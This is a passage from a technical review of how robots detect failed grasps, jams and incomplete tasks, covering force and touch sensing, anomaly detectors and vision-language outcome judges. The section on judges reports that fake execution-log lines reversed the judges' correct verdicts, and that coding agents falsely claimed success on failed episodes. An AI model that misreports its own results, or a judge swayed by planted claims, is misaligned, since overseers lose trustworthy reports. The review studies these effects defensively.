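The PyScrew data suggest that ordinary acceptance windows pass many abnormal screwdriving runs. In one experiment, West and Deuse altered the conditions in 2,400 of 5,000 runs, for example by damaging threads or placing a rubber ring under the screw head. The controller rejected 693 of the 5,000 runs (13.86%). Even if all the rejected runs were altered ones, about 71% of the altered runs passed.

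Many of those joints may have been sound, so that figure isn't a miss rate. One alteration raised the target torque to 1.5 Nm, which is still inside the window. The controller recorded torque and angle but not clamping force, so its measurements can't distinguish weak joints from harmless variations.

The curves contain more information than the windows use. *Multi-Class Error Detection in Industrial Screw Driving Operations Using Machine Learning* (2025) trained classifiers on whole torque-angle curves from the same experiment. With 50 altered and 50 normal runs per fault, the best classifier had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, above 0.90 for most faults. Glued screw tips and metal rings were among the easiest to detect, while every classifier did poorly on moisture. When normal runs outnumbered altered ones by about 25 to 1, which is still a far higher fault rate than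 on a factory line, the scores fell, and for deformed threads they fell dramatically.

### What a learned robot lacks

The teach method depends on each insertion having one characteristic curve. Factories ensure this by using the same part, fixture and programmed motion each time, so any difference in the curve probably comes from a fault. When the product changes, someone has to teach the curve again, so Jia and colleagues consider the method suited mainly to high-volume or expensive products. *Hybrid model monitoring approach for screw tightening processes* (2026) reduces the setup to 20 training curves by rescaling torque and angle, but its method still applies only to screw joints.

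A robot running a policy on varied tasks lacks this consistency. The cup may be heavier today, the arm may approach from the left, and the policy may grasp twice. In recordings by Grambow and colleagues, run times had a standard deviation of about 1.8 seconds when a learned policy plugged in a cable, and about 0.3 seconds when a fixed program drove screws. The tasks differed, so the policy may not account for the whole gap. But when the team ran its detectors live, variation in the starting position caused false alarms.

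Some windows still work with a learned policy because they don't depend on how the arm moved. If the policy brings an electric screwdriver to a known screw and hole, the torque and angle windows are as useful as they are in a factory, and so is the pressure window for a suction cup. Checks on a learned policy should therefore use readings that depend on the object and the goal rather than on the path or timing of the motion.

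### Writing a success criterion as step checks

The vial task can be written this way. The limits below are illustrative and assume a vial 16 mm wide, a sensor under each rack slot and a barcode reader.

| Step | Measurement | Accept if | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the vial | Barcode at the source | It matches the order | Stop and ask |
| Grasp | Gap between the fingers | 15 to 17 mm | Open and try again |
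| Lift | Finger gap and source sensor, 50 mm up | Gap unchanged, source empty | Look for the vial |
| Insert | Height when the downward force reaches 2 N | Within 2 mm of the slot floor | Back out and realign |
| Release | Finger gap and slot sensor, after the arm retreats | Fingers open and empty, slot occupied | Call an operator |
| Whole task | Barcodes of all the vials in the rack | Right vial in the right slot, others unmoved | Report failure |

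Each row of the table uses a reading that could show a failure even if the arm executed its commands perfectly, which rules out checks such as "gripper commanded to close." Each row also has its own response, since a bad grasp and a blocked slot need different fixes. If a reading is missing, the cell treats the result as unknown rather than as a pass.

The checks in the last two rows determine whether the task succeeded, and the others help the robot catch problems early. Because a policy can recover from a dropped vial, the checks should run when an event such as the fingers closing occurs, and run again if the policy repeats the step.

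A developer can find gaps in the list of checks by looking for wrong outcomes that would pass. The finger-gap check would pass the wrong vial, so the list also needs a barcode check. The slot sensor might accept a leaning vial, which the height check should catch. The developer can then stage these mistakes on the real robot, along with some good attempts, and adjust the limits as a factory engineer would. Placement deserves the most attention, because Bai and colleagues' automatic checks were less reliable for placements than for grasps.

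Some goals can't be reduced to a list of sensor readings. A robot can measure whether a vial is in its slot, but there is no obvious sensor or limit for checking that a shirt is folded neatly. If the developer checks only the size of the folded bundle, a crumpled shirt of the right size would also pass.

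## Detecting failure from force, torque, motor current and touch

Screwdriving cells compare their measurements with reference curves. A learned policy's motions vary too much for this, but force and touch can still reveal a failure. Whatever path the arm takes, an object in the gripper has weight, a jammed plug resists the push, and a slipping cup vibrates against the fingers.

*Learning Physical Interaction* (Shan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes force sensing, which measures the overall load on the arm or its tool, from tactile sensing, which measures local detail such as the spread of pressure over a fingertip. A gripper's finger position and the sound of contact also provide evidence.

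| Signal | What it measures | Failures it can show | What confuses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper opening | Gap between the fingers | Missed grasp, dropped object | Thin or soft objects, a wrong object of the same width |
| Wrist force and torque | Total load beyond the wrist | Lost object, jam, collision | The gripper's own weight and acceleration, sensor drift |
| Joint torque from motor current | Load on each joint | Collision, jam, missing heavy object | Friction, errors in the model of the arm |
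| Tactile pads | Pressure and sideways force at the fingers | Slip, weak or uneven grip | Contact outside the pads |
| Sound | Vibration from contact | Drops, scraping, a missing click | Motors, noise in the room |

### Checking a grasp

The simplest way to check a grasp is to measure the gap between the fingers. This suits a rigid object of known width, such as the vial. It works badly for a playing card, which may be thinner than the error in the finger position, or for a sponge that the fingers can squeeze almost flat.

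Weight is separate evidence. A 0.2 kg object adds about 2 N to the load on a force sensor at the wrist. But the sensor also carries the gripper, and its reading combines weight with the effect of acceleration. For vertical motion, it reads

$$F = (m_{\text{gripper}} + m_{\text{object}})(g + a)$$

where $g$ is 9.8 m/s² and $a$ is the upward acceleration. With a 1 kg gripper, the readings would be:

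| Gripper | Motion | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Still | 9.8 N |
| Holding the object | Still | 11.8 N |
| Empty | Accelerating upward at 2 m/s² | 11.8 N |

An empty gripper that is speeding up can produce the same force reading as a full one at rest. The robot should pause after the lift and compare the load with a reading it took before the grasp. It should take both readings in the same pose, because tilting the wrist shifts part of the gripper's weight from one axis of the sensor to another.

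Random sensor noise is a smaller problem because averaging removes most of it. Suppose single readings scatter by 0.3 N. At 120 readings per second, the average over half a second scatters by only about 0.04 N if the errors are independent. Noise that small won't push the average across a threshold of 1 N, halfway between empty and full, but slow drift or a cable tugging on the gripper still could. A 10 g vial adds only 0.1 N, which those errors could easily hide, so the gap between the fingers is the better check.

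An object can pass a grasp check and still slip out of the gripper. When two fingers hold the 0.2 kg object from the sides, each supports about 1 N of its weight through friction. The object stays in place as long as this friction force is below the finger's squeezing force times the coefficient of friction. If the coefficient is 0.4, each finger must squeeze with at least 2.5 N. A tactile pad that measures both forces can warn when the ratio of friction force to squeezing force approaches 0.4, but the true limit changes if the object is wet or dusty.

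The start of a slip also produces a brief vibration. Shan and colleagues note that a static pressure map can miss such short events, while sensors for vibration or rapid changes in stress can detect them. Vibrations also travel through a held tool, so a fingertip sensor may pick up contact at the tool's far end.

Motor current can substitute for touch sensing in some hands. In *Current as Touch*, Ma, Yao and colleagues (2026) found that a simple model using current and joint position predicted contact force with a typical error of about 0.10 N on one robot hand and 0.17 N on another. The current changes little while the fingers move freely, but climbs steeply if they move even slightly further after meeting an object. The raw signal is noisy, and smoothing it delays the response to sudden contact.

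Ma and colleagues used motor current to adjust the grip rather than to raise an alarm. In a test of holding a bottle with 250 g of water, a policy that received current readings kept the bottle stable in every trial, compared with 16.7% of trials for a policy that didn't. With 350 g, the rates were 41.7% and 0%. The current evidently contained information about the load that the policy couldn't get from the hand's position alone.

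*Steerable and Reactive Grasping Through Modular Design with a Three-Point Interface* (2026) treats a finger as in contact when its joints have almost stopped and the estimated external torque on them is above a threshold. On the real hand, a tactile signal also counts as contact. A hand that closes on itself would also meet the joint and torque conditions, so the robot still needs to check the gap between the fingers.

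Adding touch sensors can make a policy worse. In *ContactBench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of everyday contact tasks, policies with tactile sensing sometimes reacted to signals that didn't reliably indicate the state of the task. On one task, both tactile policies stopped too early, a major reason they did worse than their camera-only versions. In other cases, the important contact happened in places the sensors didn't cover.

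### Estimating outside torque from motor current

Many cheaper arms have no force sensor, and *FACTR 2* (2026) points out that adding one can cost more than the arm. Most arms do report motor current, though, and a motor's torque is roughly proportional to it:

$$\tau_m = K I_m$$

Here $I_m$ is the current and $K$ is the motor's torque constant. Much of this torque goes into moving and supporting the arm itself. In free motion, the arm needs

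$$\tau_f = M(q)\ddot{q} + C(q,\dot{q})\dot{q} + g(q) + \tau_{\text{other}}$$

where $q$, $\dot{q}$ and $\ddot{q}$ are the joint angles, speeds and accelerations. The first term is the torque that accelerates the arm's mass. The second covers the forces that moving joints exert on one another, $g(q)$ is the torque that holds the arm up against gravity, and $\tau_{\text{other}}$ is mainly friction. Any remaining torque must be acting on something outside the arm:

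$$\tau_{\text{ext}} = \tau_m - \tau_f$$

In an illustrative example, a robot arm lifts an object slowly, at a steady speed, 0.6 m out from the shoulder joint. The joint's motor draws 5 A and produces 2 Nm per ampere, so its torque is 10 Nm. The model predicts 8.0 Nm for gravity and 0.8 Nm for friction. The remaining 1.2 Nm, divided by 0.6 m, gives 2 N, the weight of the 0.2 kg object.

Now suppose the gripper is empty, but holding the arm up takes 5% more torque than the model predicts, and cold grease adds 0.4 Nm of friction. Together, these leave 0.8 Nm unexplained, and the robot appears to be holding 0.14 kg. Averaging doesn't help because the error is nearly the same in every reading. The alarm threshold has to be above 0.8 Nm, so the monitor will miss any contact too weak to exceed it.

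*Proprioceptive Robot Collision Detection through Gaussian Process Regression* (2019) describes the usual way to measure this floor. Engineers move the arm without letting it touch anything, record the false torque estimates and set the threshold from them.

Friction is especially hard to predict because it reverses with the direction of motion, differs between a moving and a stationary joint, and changes with temperature. Play in the gears adds errors that depend on how the joint has just moved. *FACTR 2* therefore replaces the equation for $\tau_f$ with a neural network with a memory of recent motion. The network trains for one minute on ten minutes of contact-free movement, and its estimates are reportedly comparable to those from dedicated joint-torque sensors. Anything absent from those ten minutes, such as a heavier gripper, would still appear in the estimates as an outside force.

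The equation for $\tau_f$ also requires joint acceleration, and calculating that from position readings amplifies their noise. A momentum observer avoids the calculation by tracking the arm's momentum, $p = M(q)\dot{q}$. It predicts how the known torques should change the momentum and attributes any difference to outside contact. *Steerable and Reactive Grasping Through Modular Design with a Three-Point Interface* uses this form:

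$$\hat{\tau}_{\text{ext}}(t) = K_o\left[p(t) - p(0) - \int_0^t \left(\tau - g(q) + C^{\top}\dot{q} + \hat{\tau}_{\text{ext}}\right)dt'\right]$$

The sign is the reverse of the earlier one, because this $\tau_{\text{ext}}$ is the torque that the surroundings exert on the robot. $K_o$ is the observer's gain. If the model is exact, differentiating gives

$$\frac{d\hat{\tau}_{\text{ext}}}{dt} = K_o\left(\tau_{\text{ext}} - \hat{\tau}_{\text{ext}}\right)$$

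so the estimate keeps moving toward the true value. With a gain of 20 per second, it covers 63% of a sudden change in 50 milliseconds. A higher gain speeds it up but lets through more noise.

Any friction missing from the model still ends up in the observer's estimate, so the observer doesn't remove the floor. *Learning-Enhanced Observer for Sensorless Task-Null-Space Compliant Control* (2026) says that friction and unmodeled dynamics prevent a conventional momentum observer from reliably replacing a force sensor. *Enabling Scalable Kinesthetic Teaching via Observer-based Hand-guiding with Active Support* (2026) notes that the errors carry over when software converts the joint torques into a force at the tool.

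### Learning from normal runs

A threshold on one force reading can catch a hard collision, but a misaligned plug may change several signals slightly. Learned detectors can combine those signals.

An anomaly detector needs only normal runs for training. A reconstruction model compresses a short window of readings and then rebuilds it, while a prediction model forecasts the next readings. In either case, a large error suggests that the robot is in a situation unlike those in training. A supervised classifier learns from examples labeled as normal or failed. It can learn to ignore harmless variation, but it may not recognize a kind of failure that is missing from its examples.

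Detectors of both types have a long history. In the 2010s, some researchers used hidden Markov models, which represent a task as a series of unseen stages, each with its own typical readings. They treated a run as suspicious if its readings were improbable under the model. Grambow and colleagues consider such methods hard to scale because they require a lot of knowledge about each process. They also cite Park, Hoshi and Kemp's 2017 monitor for robot-assisted feeding, which used an autoencoder (a reconstruction model) with a memory and took sound as one of its inputs. Adding more kinds of signal generally improved detection.

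In 2025, Grambow and colleagues tested autoencoders on three industrial tasks. A learned policy inserted plugs, a fixed program drove screws, and a force controller polished metal parts. They recorded 20 normal and 50 failed runs of the plug task, 140 normal and 40 failed runs of the screw task, and 30 normal and 50 failed runs of the polishing task, all at 500 readings per second. The inputs included the forces on the tool and, for the plug task, the positions of the gripper's fingers.

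For each signal $i$, the detector calculates the average reconstruction error over a window of $T$ readings:

$$L_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left|x_{t,i} - x'_{t,i}\right|$$

where $x$ is the real reading and $x'$ the reconstructed one. The alarm threshold is the largest such error on normal runs that the model didn't train on.

| Task | Failure | AUROC | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug insertion | Someone pushes the arm | 1.00 | 3 ms |
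| Plug insertion | Plug missing or wrong object held | 0.99 | 0 ms |
| Plug insertion | Plug misaligned | 0.98 | 31 ms |
| Plug insertion | Socket displaced | 0.78 | 180 ms |
| Screwing | No thread in the hole | 0.84 | 92 ms |
| Screwing | Screw missing | 0.52 | 0 ms |
| Polishing | Someone pushes the arm | 0.93 | 182 ms |
| Polishing | Part displaced | 0.37 | 0 ms |
| Polishing | Wrong sandpaper | 0.14 | 0 ms |

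An AUROC of 0.14 is worse than guessing. It means the detector usually scored runs with the wrong sandpaper as more normal than good runs. Force varies a lot during ordinary polishing, and Grambow and colleagues say this variation hid the small changes these failures caused.

The delays are less impressive than they look. An alarm already sounding when the failure begins has no delay, so frequent false alarms can produce a very low figure. Some of the zero delays come from operators marking the failure before it happened. The tests also used thresholds tuned on each type of failure, which a new installation wouldn't have.

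The results for a missing plug and a missing screw probably differed for two reasons, though the study didn't test this explanation. Only the plug detector had the finger positions, which would show directly that the gripper was empty. Also, a screwdriver without a screw meets little resistance, and the autoencoder had seen plenty of low-force movement in normal runs.

Choosing the threshold was also difficult. When someone pushed the arm during plug insertion, the scores separated normal from abnormal readings almost perfectly. But a threshold set from normal runs gave an F1 score of only 0.54, compared with 0.99 for one tuned on examples of that failure. More normal data didn't always help. In one comparison on the plug task, AUROC fell from 0.86 with 10 demonstrations to 0.78 with all 20, perhaps because the extra demonstrations made the range of "normal" too broad.

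### Forecasting trouble before it happens

In *MAIA*, Qiao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) try to predict trouble from the policy's planned actions, whereas a reconstruction error appears only once something has gone wrong. Their model takes recent video and wrist forces, along with the next 50 planned steps (about 1.7 seconds of motion), and forecasts the video and forces that should follow. A smaller network uses this forecast to estimate the chance of an anomaly.

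The forecasting model learns only from normal runs, while the smaller network also trains on labeled anomalies. The data consist of 2,852 recordings from a Franka arm across 18 tasks, such as inserting plugs, wiping surfaces and opening drawers. Annotators found at least one anomaly in 1,817 of the recordings. They labeled problems during the interaction regardless of the final result, so a plug that jams briefly before going in counts as an anomaly but not as a failed task.

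On the 13 tasks used for the main training, MAIA's balanced accuracy was 0.765. It gave a sustained warning before 46% of anomalies, and the median warning came 28 steps, or about 0.9 seconds, before the anomaly.

Adding force data to video and planned actions raised balanced accuracy from 0.665 to 0.765. Video alone gave 0.689. The gain from force was especially large for wiping, where a camera may not show whether the eraser is pressing on the board.

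On five new tasks, MAIA scored 0.710 after further training on ten recordings of each task and 0.615 without that training. SAFE-LSTM, a supervised monitor, scored 0.724 on familiar tasks but 0.495 on the new ones, for which it had no further training. Two detectors that learned only from normal runs also scored about 0.50 on the new tasks, even though Qiao and colleagues had refitted them to normal runs of each task.

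The forecasts also helped a robot choose its actions. A VLA called $\pi_{0.5}$ proposed eight action chunks at a time, and the robot executed the one with the lowest predicted chance of an anomaly. Over 540 trials per method, success rose from 52.6% to 61.5%. On insertion tasks, success stayed at 63.3%, although MAIA's predictions were most accurate there. This may be because all eight proposals often had the same alignment error, leaving no good one to choose.

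### Why one force peak is not enough

Insertion also shows why a monitor needs more than the force at a given moment. Suppose a plug has to travel 18 mm into a socket. The force rises to 15 N when the plug seats correctly at the bottom, but also when it catches on the front of the socket and stops immediately. An alarm set at 15 N would sound in both cases, and a rule that treated 15 N as success would accept both.

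A factory cell can distinguish a seated plug from a jammed one by checking position as well as force, but a policy often works with objects whose positions are uncertain by several millimeters. The history of force and position readings gives the distance traveled since first contact, which is 18 mm for the seated plug and almost nothing for the jammed one. It can also show whether the force rose while the plug was moving steadily or while it was stuck.

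*CoTacWAM* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses a small detector that learns from this kind of history. The detector runs separately from the policy and takes as input the force and torque from two tactile pads and the motion of the arm and gripper. Its recurrent network, with 128 hidden units, keeps a summary of past readings and outputs a failure score at each step. The detector is a classifier trained on labeled contact and motion events.

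The detector confirms a failure only when the score has stayed above a threshold for a set interval and the sensor readings are valid and recent. For example, with a threshold of 0.8 and an interval of half a second, a score of 0.95 lasting a tenth of a second would not trigger the alarm. A longer interval filters out more of the brief disturbances, but the robot pushes on a jammed plug for longer before it responds.

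Once the detector confirms a failure, the policy receives a record of the forces at that moment and an instruction to correct the problem. For a jammed plug, the correction is to back the plug out without dropping it. The detector then uses a second output to check that the plug is still in the gripper and that the resistance has fallen, before the policy resumes the task.

In tests on recorded insertions, the detector caught 95.0% of failures, and in 86.3% of failed attempts it also confirmed the recovery. The labels came from rules applied to the recordings, so these figures measure agreement with the rules rather than with a human observer. Jin and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate, so the 95.0% is hard to judge on its own.

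The results on the robot are more persuasive. With retries, success rose from 10 to 16 out of 20 trials for plug insertion and from 16 to 20 out of 20 for wiping a whiteboard. With so few trials, chance could explain part of the gain, but retries worked much better here than in RUIBench, where they rarely succeeded after a failed grasp. One likely reason is that Jin and colleagues trained their policy on demonstrations of how to correct these failures.

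## Judging a finished attempt from images and video

A force sensor can show that a plug is jammed, but it can't show that a shirt is neatly folded or that the block in the bowl is the red one, which a camera often can. An outcome judge that works from images also needs no access to the policy or to the robot's other sensors, so a research group can use the same judge on recordings from many robots.

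### From a recording to a verdict

The judge receives the instruction and some part of the recording. Using only the last frame takes the least compute, but a picture of a cup on a shelf doesn't show whether the robot put it there or it was there from the start. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) tested a judge on robots and labs absent from the judge's robot training data. The AUROC was 0.776 with only the final frame and 0.890 with ten frames spread evenly across the attempt.

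Other systems choose frames differently. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) selects one key frame rather than always using the last, because by then the arm may hide the result or the clearest moment may have passed. A vision-language model compares the key frame with the first frame and with a reference image of a success. Navasardyan and colleagues gave the whole video to models that accepted video, and 32 evenly spaced frames to the others.

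The prompt also has to state the success criterion. "Did the robot put the cup on the shelf?" leaves unclear whether a cup that the robot placed and then knocked off counts as a success. Under the prompt in *WorldFailBench* (2026), this is a success because the task was complete at some point in the video. Chen counts it as a failure because the task has to be complete at the end. Two judges could therefore disagree about the same video without either making a mistake, so the prompt should follow the same rule as the task.

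The simplest answer format is yes or no. *WorldFailBench* adds "unjudgeable" for videos with too little evidence. *RM-VLM* (2026) includes a prompt that asks for the first frame in which the whole task is complete, or −1 if there isn't one. This makes the verdict easier to check, because a person can go straight to that frame.

A judge can also output a probability. Before a VLM writes a word, it assigns a score to each possible next piece of text. Chen takes the scores for "true" ($z_1$) and "false" ($z_0$) and converts them into a probability of success:

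$$p = \frac{e^{(z_1+b_1)/T}}{e^{(z_0+b_0)/T}+e^{(z_1+b_1)/T}}$$

The offsets $b_0$ and $b_1$ and the temperature $T$ are constants that adjust the probabilities. In RoboJev, the offsets are almost zero and $T$ is 0.9, chosen to fit labeled validation attempts. If "true" scores 2 points higher than "false," the probability is $1/(1+e^{-2/0.9})$, or about 0.90. A verdict takes about 0.26 seconds on one H100 GPU because the model doesn't have to write anything. Chen puts the computing cost at about $0.19 per 1,000 attempts, excluding video handling.

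The prompt should not include the robot's own account of the attempt. Zhao and Yang (2026), in *Execution Logs Sway VLM Judges of Robot Progress*, showed VLMs short segments of robot video and asked whether the robot was moving toward its goal or away from it. They focused on segments where the robot was moving away and the VLM classified them correctly. To check that the VLM was using the motion, they also required it to give the opposite answer when they reversed the frames.

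Zhao and Yang then added one line from a made-up execution log, saying that the robot was advancing the task. GPT-6.1 Sol changed its correct verdict on 32 of 91 segments. A neutral line about how the camera recorded the frames changed none. They also had another model, GPT-6 Luna, write eight fake completion messages per task, and used the first one that worked. These messages reversed 37 of Qwen3.7 Flash's 73 correct verdicts, compared with 7 for unrelated log lines chosen the same way. They had no detectable effect on Gemini 3.8 Flash.

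Warning GPT-6.1 Sol that the log might be inaccurate cut its reversals from 32 to 1, but leaving the log out is simpler. The coding agents in RUIBench claimed success in most of their failed episodes, and a judge that reads such a claim may repeat it.

Zhao and Yang cite work by Jeung and colleagues in which paraphrasing the task instruction reversed a VLM's verdict on identical behavior. Chen didn't test RoboJev for this.

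### From one classifier per task to one judge for many

Robotics teams used to train a separate image classifier for each task. *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (Du, Konyushkova and colleagues, 2023) compared that approach with a single VLM. The six tasks were inserting and removing a small, medium or large gear with a robot arm. The older approach used six copies of ResNet-18, a small image network, each fine-tuned for one task. An attempt passed only if the classifier labeled its first frame a failure and its last frame a success, so a gear already in place didn't count.

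For the new approach, Du and colleagues fine-tuned Flamingo, a VLM with 3 billion parameters, on all six tasks at once. They trained it to detect success by answering yes or no to a question about a short clip, in the form "Did the robot successfully…?" People had labeled 101,789 demonstrations for the purpose. The table gives balanced accuracy on the tasks where the VLM gained most and least from the new approach.

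| Task and test | Separate classifier | One VLM |
|---|---|---|
| Insert large gear, usual camera | 99.1% | 95.0% |
| Insert large gear, new camera angle | 50.9% | 89.7% |
| Insert large gear, extra objects in view | 71.8% | 90.6% |
| Remove small gear, usual camera | 97.3% | 82.1% |
| Remove small gear, new camera angle | 85.8% | 76.7% |
| Remove small gear, extra objects in view | 93.6% | 82.4% |

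The classifiers did better under familiar conditions, but moving the camera reduced three of the six to close to chance. The VLM lost less than 10 points on every task and did better than the classifiers on five of the six. It may have done poorly on removal because it had five times as much training data for insertion.

The VLM was also slightly more accurate on new instructions. In a simulated house, Du and colleagues tested it on tasks missing from its training data, such as arranging objects in a square after training on arcs and triangles. Its balanced accuracy was 59.3%, compared with 49.9% for a model designed for that house. Human raters reached only about 88%, because they sometimes disagreed with one another. Without fine-tuning, Flamingo's accuracy was close to chance.

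The VLM's lower accuracy under familiar conditions may not matter much when the judge filters training data. Du and colleagues trained a separate policy on the demonstrations each judge had passed. Over 100 trials of inserting the large gear, the policy trained on the VLM's selection succeeded 30% of the time and the one trained on the classifier's selection 33%, a difference too small to show which selection was better.

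By 2026, developers could use general-purpose VLMs as judges without fine-tuning, and Google was offering success detection as a feature of its robotics models. *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, 2026) describes a model that combines several camera views to decide when a pen is in its holder. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes its successor, which works from raw video instead of still images. Hansen and Xu say this should help it catch spills and slips partway through an attempt. They report that it finds the moment of a key event with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. It assigns frames to the correct fifth of the task's progress 57.4% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. These are Google's own figures, and they don't measure how often the model judges a failed attempt successful.

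### Thirteen detectors on fourteen sources

Most failure benchmarks come from a single collection effort that uses the same robots, cameras and way of producing failures throughout. A detector can do well on one by learning patterns specific to that collection. FailBench, by Navasardyan and colleagues, combines 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, 12 with real robots and two simulated. Of these attempts, 1,176 failed, and about three-quarters of the failures happened naturally. In most of the rest, someone staged the mistake or edited a recording to create one.

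The labels came from the original sources. Navasardyan and colleagues checked about a quarter of the attempts by hand and replaced any whose label was wrong or unclear. They then tested six general-purpose VLMs, two trained for general robot work, and five models fine-tuned to detect robot failures.

The table shows balanced accuracy. The mean covers 13 of the 14 sources, because the other one has no successful attempts. The best score was highest on the "staged mistakes" source and lowest on "assembly".

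| Detector | Type | Mean | Staged mistakes | Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | General | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | General | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | General | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o | General | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | General | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| Guardian | Specialist | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| RoboReward-8B | Specialist | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
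| Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 | Robot work | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| ViFailback-8B | Specialist | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| HY-Embodied-0.5 | Robot work | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B-Thinking | General | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| RoboFAC-7B | Specialist | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| FailSense-Calvin-3B | Specialist | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.49 |

The best mean, 0.77, corresponds to about one wrong verdict in four when successes and failures are equally common. Scores also vary widely between sources. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.89 on a set of bin-picking attempts but 0.60 on a large collection of human-operated robots, where Gemma scored 0.71. The best judge on average may therefore not be the best for a particular robot.

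The assembly source contains recordings of people operating a Franka arm to assemble and take apart pieces on a standard test board. A peg that stops just short of its seat looks much like one that is fully inserted. Every detector scored too close to guessing to be useful on these recordings, though 0.60 isn't a firm upper limit. With only 124 attempts, a score of 0.60 has a 95% margin of about 0.09 either way, and Gemma reached 0.61 in a later run with different settings.

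Navasardyan and colleagues conclude that detectors are nearly perfect when an object's visible motion shows whether the attempt succeeded, but close to guessing when success depends on contact. For example, the detectors usually noticed when a robot took an object of the wrong color, but often failed to notice when a gripper had closed on nothing. The assembly scores support the claim about contact, although those tasks also involve small, unfamiliar parts. The claim about visible motion has weaker support because it rests on errors that the team read by hand without a fixed procedure, and nobody has sorted all 2,197 attempts by the kind of evidence needed to judge them.

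### The lean toward success

When the evidence was ambiguous, the judges tended to answer "success." Most of the examples come from Gemma, because Navasardyan and colleagues could read its written reasoning:

- A robot dropped an apple about a minute into the recording, and the bowl stayed empty. Gemma's reasoning described the apple as clearly visible inside the bowl.
- From one camera, some grapes seemed to be between the gripper's fingers. Two other views showed them still on the table, but Gemma accepted the first view.
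- A toy ended up at the mouth of a drawer. Gemma raised the question of whether it was inside, never answered it, and passed the attempt.
- After a failed attempt to stack objects, Gemma wrote, "Is there any reason to believe it failed? No."

In the last two cases, Gemma identified the right condition to check, but passed the attempts because there was no proof of failure, instead of requiring proof of success. It also passed attempts that could not have worked, such as one in which the bowl was upside down throughout.

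Gemini 3 Flash detected only 40% of 30 staged kitchen failures and GPT-4o detected 53%, compared with 73% for Gemma. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, also erred towards reporting success. When it judged RUIBench episodes from their final images, it accepted false completions far more often than it rejected true ones. Those false completions were probably harder to judge than average, because an agent had already misjudged each one. In Zhao and Yang's tests without a log, the three judges were right on 87 to 95% of segments where the robot was making progress and 78 to 89% of those where it was moving further from its goal.

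Not all judges lean toward reporting success. RoboFAC-7B and ViFailback-8B answered "failure" to almost everything. A developer therefore needs to measure a judge's errors on successes and failures separately before relying on it. If the judge outputs a probability, raising the threshold for success is a direct way to reduce the number of failures it accepts, though it will also reject more good attempts.

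Gemma's mistakes weren't simply the result of answering too quickly, so longer reasoning is unlikely to be a simple fix. Its reasoning averaged 1,868 characters when it was wrong and 1,464 when it was right. Harder attempts may lead to more reasoning, so this difference doesn't show that extra reasoning causes mistakes.

### Cropping helps a little, voting less

The evidence that an attempt succeeded or failed may occupy only a few dozen pixels in a picture of the whole workspace. Navasardyan and colleagues therefore added a step before the judgment. A VLM receives the instruction and four frames from across the attempt, and draws a box around the region that should show the outcome. The software crops the fixed camera views to that box, leaves the views from moving cameras whole, and passes them all to the judge, which works as before.

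Cropping raised the mean balanced accuracy by 2.3 points, from 0.773 to 0.797, when Gemini 3 Flash did both jobs. It corrected 223 verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong. The score rose most on one of the simulated sources, by 10.7 points, and fell by 4.5 points on bin picking. On assembly, it rose only from 0.567 to 0.591.

Cropping seems to help by removing distractions rather than by showing more detail. In a separate test with Gemma as the judge, cropping raised the mean from 0.768 to 0.787. Keeping the full frame but blacking out everything outside the box gave almost the same result, 0.784. Enlarging the crop to the original frame size gave only 0.774.

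Voting helped even less. A majority vote of the three strongest detectors scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best single detector, at about three times the cost. On assembly, the vote scored 0.55.

The likely reason is that the detectors often misjudge the same attempts, and a majority vote can't correct a mistake that most of them make. If three judges were right 77%, 75% and 69% of the time and their errors were unrelated, a majority vote would be right about 83% of the time. But Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma both misjudged 27% of the attempts that at least one of them got wrong. At their error rates, that share would be about 14% if their errors were unrelated.

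### Fine-tuned specialists did no better than their base models

All five specialists scored below every general-purpose VLM except the smallest. That comparison mixes models of different sizes and designs, so Navasardyan and colleagues also compared each specialist with the model its developers built it from, using the same prompt and images.

| Specialist | Specialist's mean | Base model's mean |
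|---|---|---|
| Guardian | 0.627 | 0.629 |
| RoboReward-8B | 0.619 | 0.675 |
| ViFailback-8B | 0.587 | 0.675 |
| RoboFAC-7B | 0.514 | 0.555 |
| FailSense-Calvin-3B | 0.503 | 0.506 |

Guardian and FailSense scored about the same as their base models, while the other three were clearly worse. Guardian did much better than its base model on two familiar sources, which came from its own developers, scoring 0.85 and 0.74 compared with 0.56 and 0.58. On the other eleven, it did worse, averaging 0.596 compared with 0.639. Its scores on its developers' sources roughly match the published ones, so the test setup doesn't explain the drop on the others.

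Published scores can hide such problems when most test attempts are failures. RoboFAC-7B's 80.6% was barely above the score for always answering "failure." ViFailback's test set has 445 failures and 55 successes, so always answering "failure" would score 89.0% there. ViFailback reports 90.0% for an untuned Qwen3-VL-8B on that set, only one point higher.

### RoboJev at home and away

Chen built RoboJev by fine-tuning JEV-27B-VL, an open VLM, on 52,598 attempts. The attempts came from research datasets, videos posted by hobbyists and other users, and ArmnetBench, a set of trials on low-cost SO-101 arms. Chen used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the model's original weights fixed.

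For part of the data, Chen also penalized RoboJev for moving away from its base model's answers. The training loss for one attempt is

$$\mathcal{L} = w\,\mathrm{CE}(y,q_\theta) + \lambda a\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_0\,\|\,q_\theta)$$

The first term measures how badly RoboJev's probabilities $q_\theta$ fit the correct label $y$, with a weight $w$ that helps balance successes and failures. The second is a penalty that grows as $q_\theta$ moves away from the base model's probabilities $q_0$, and is meant to preserve what the base model could already do. Here $\lambda$ is 1, and $a$ is 1 for most of the research data and 0 for the rest.

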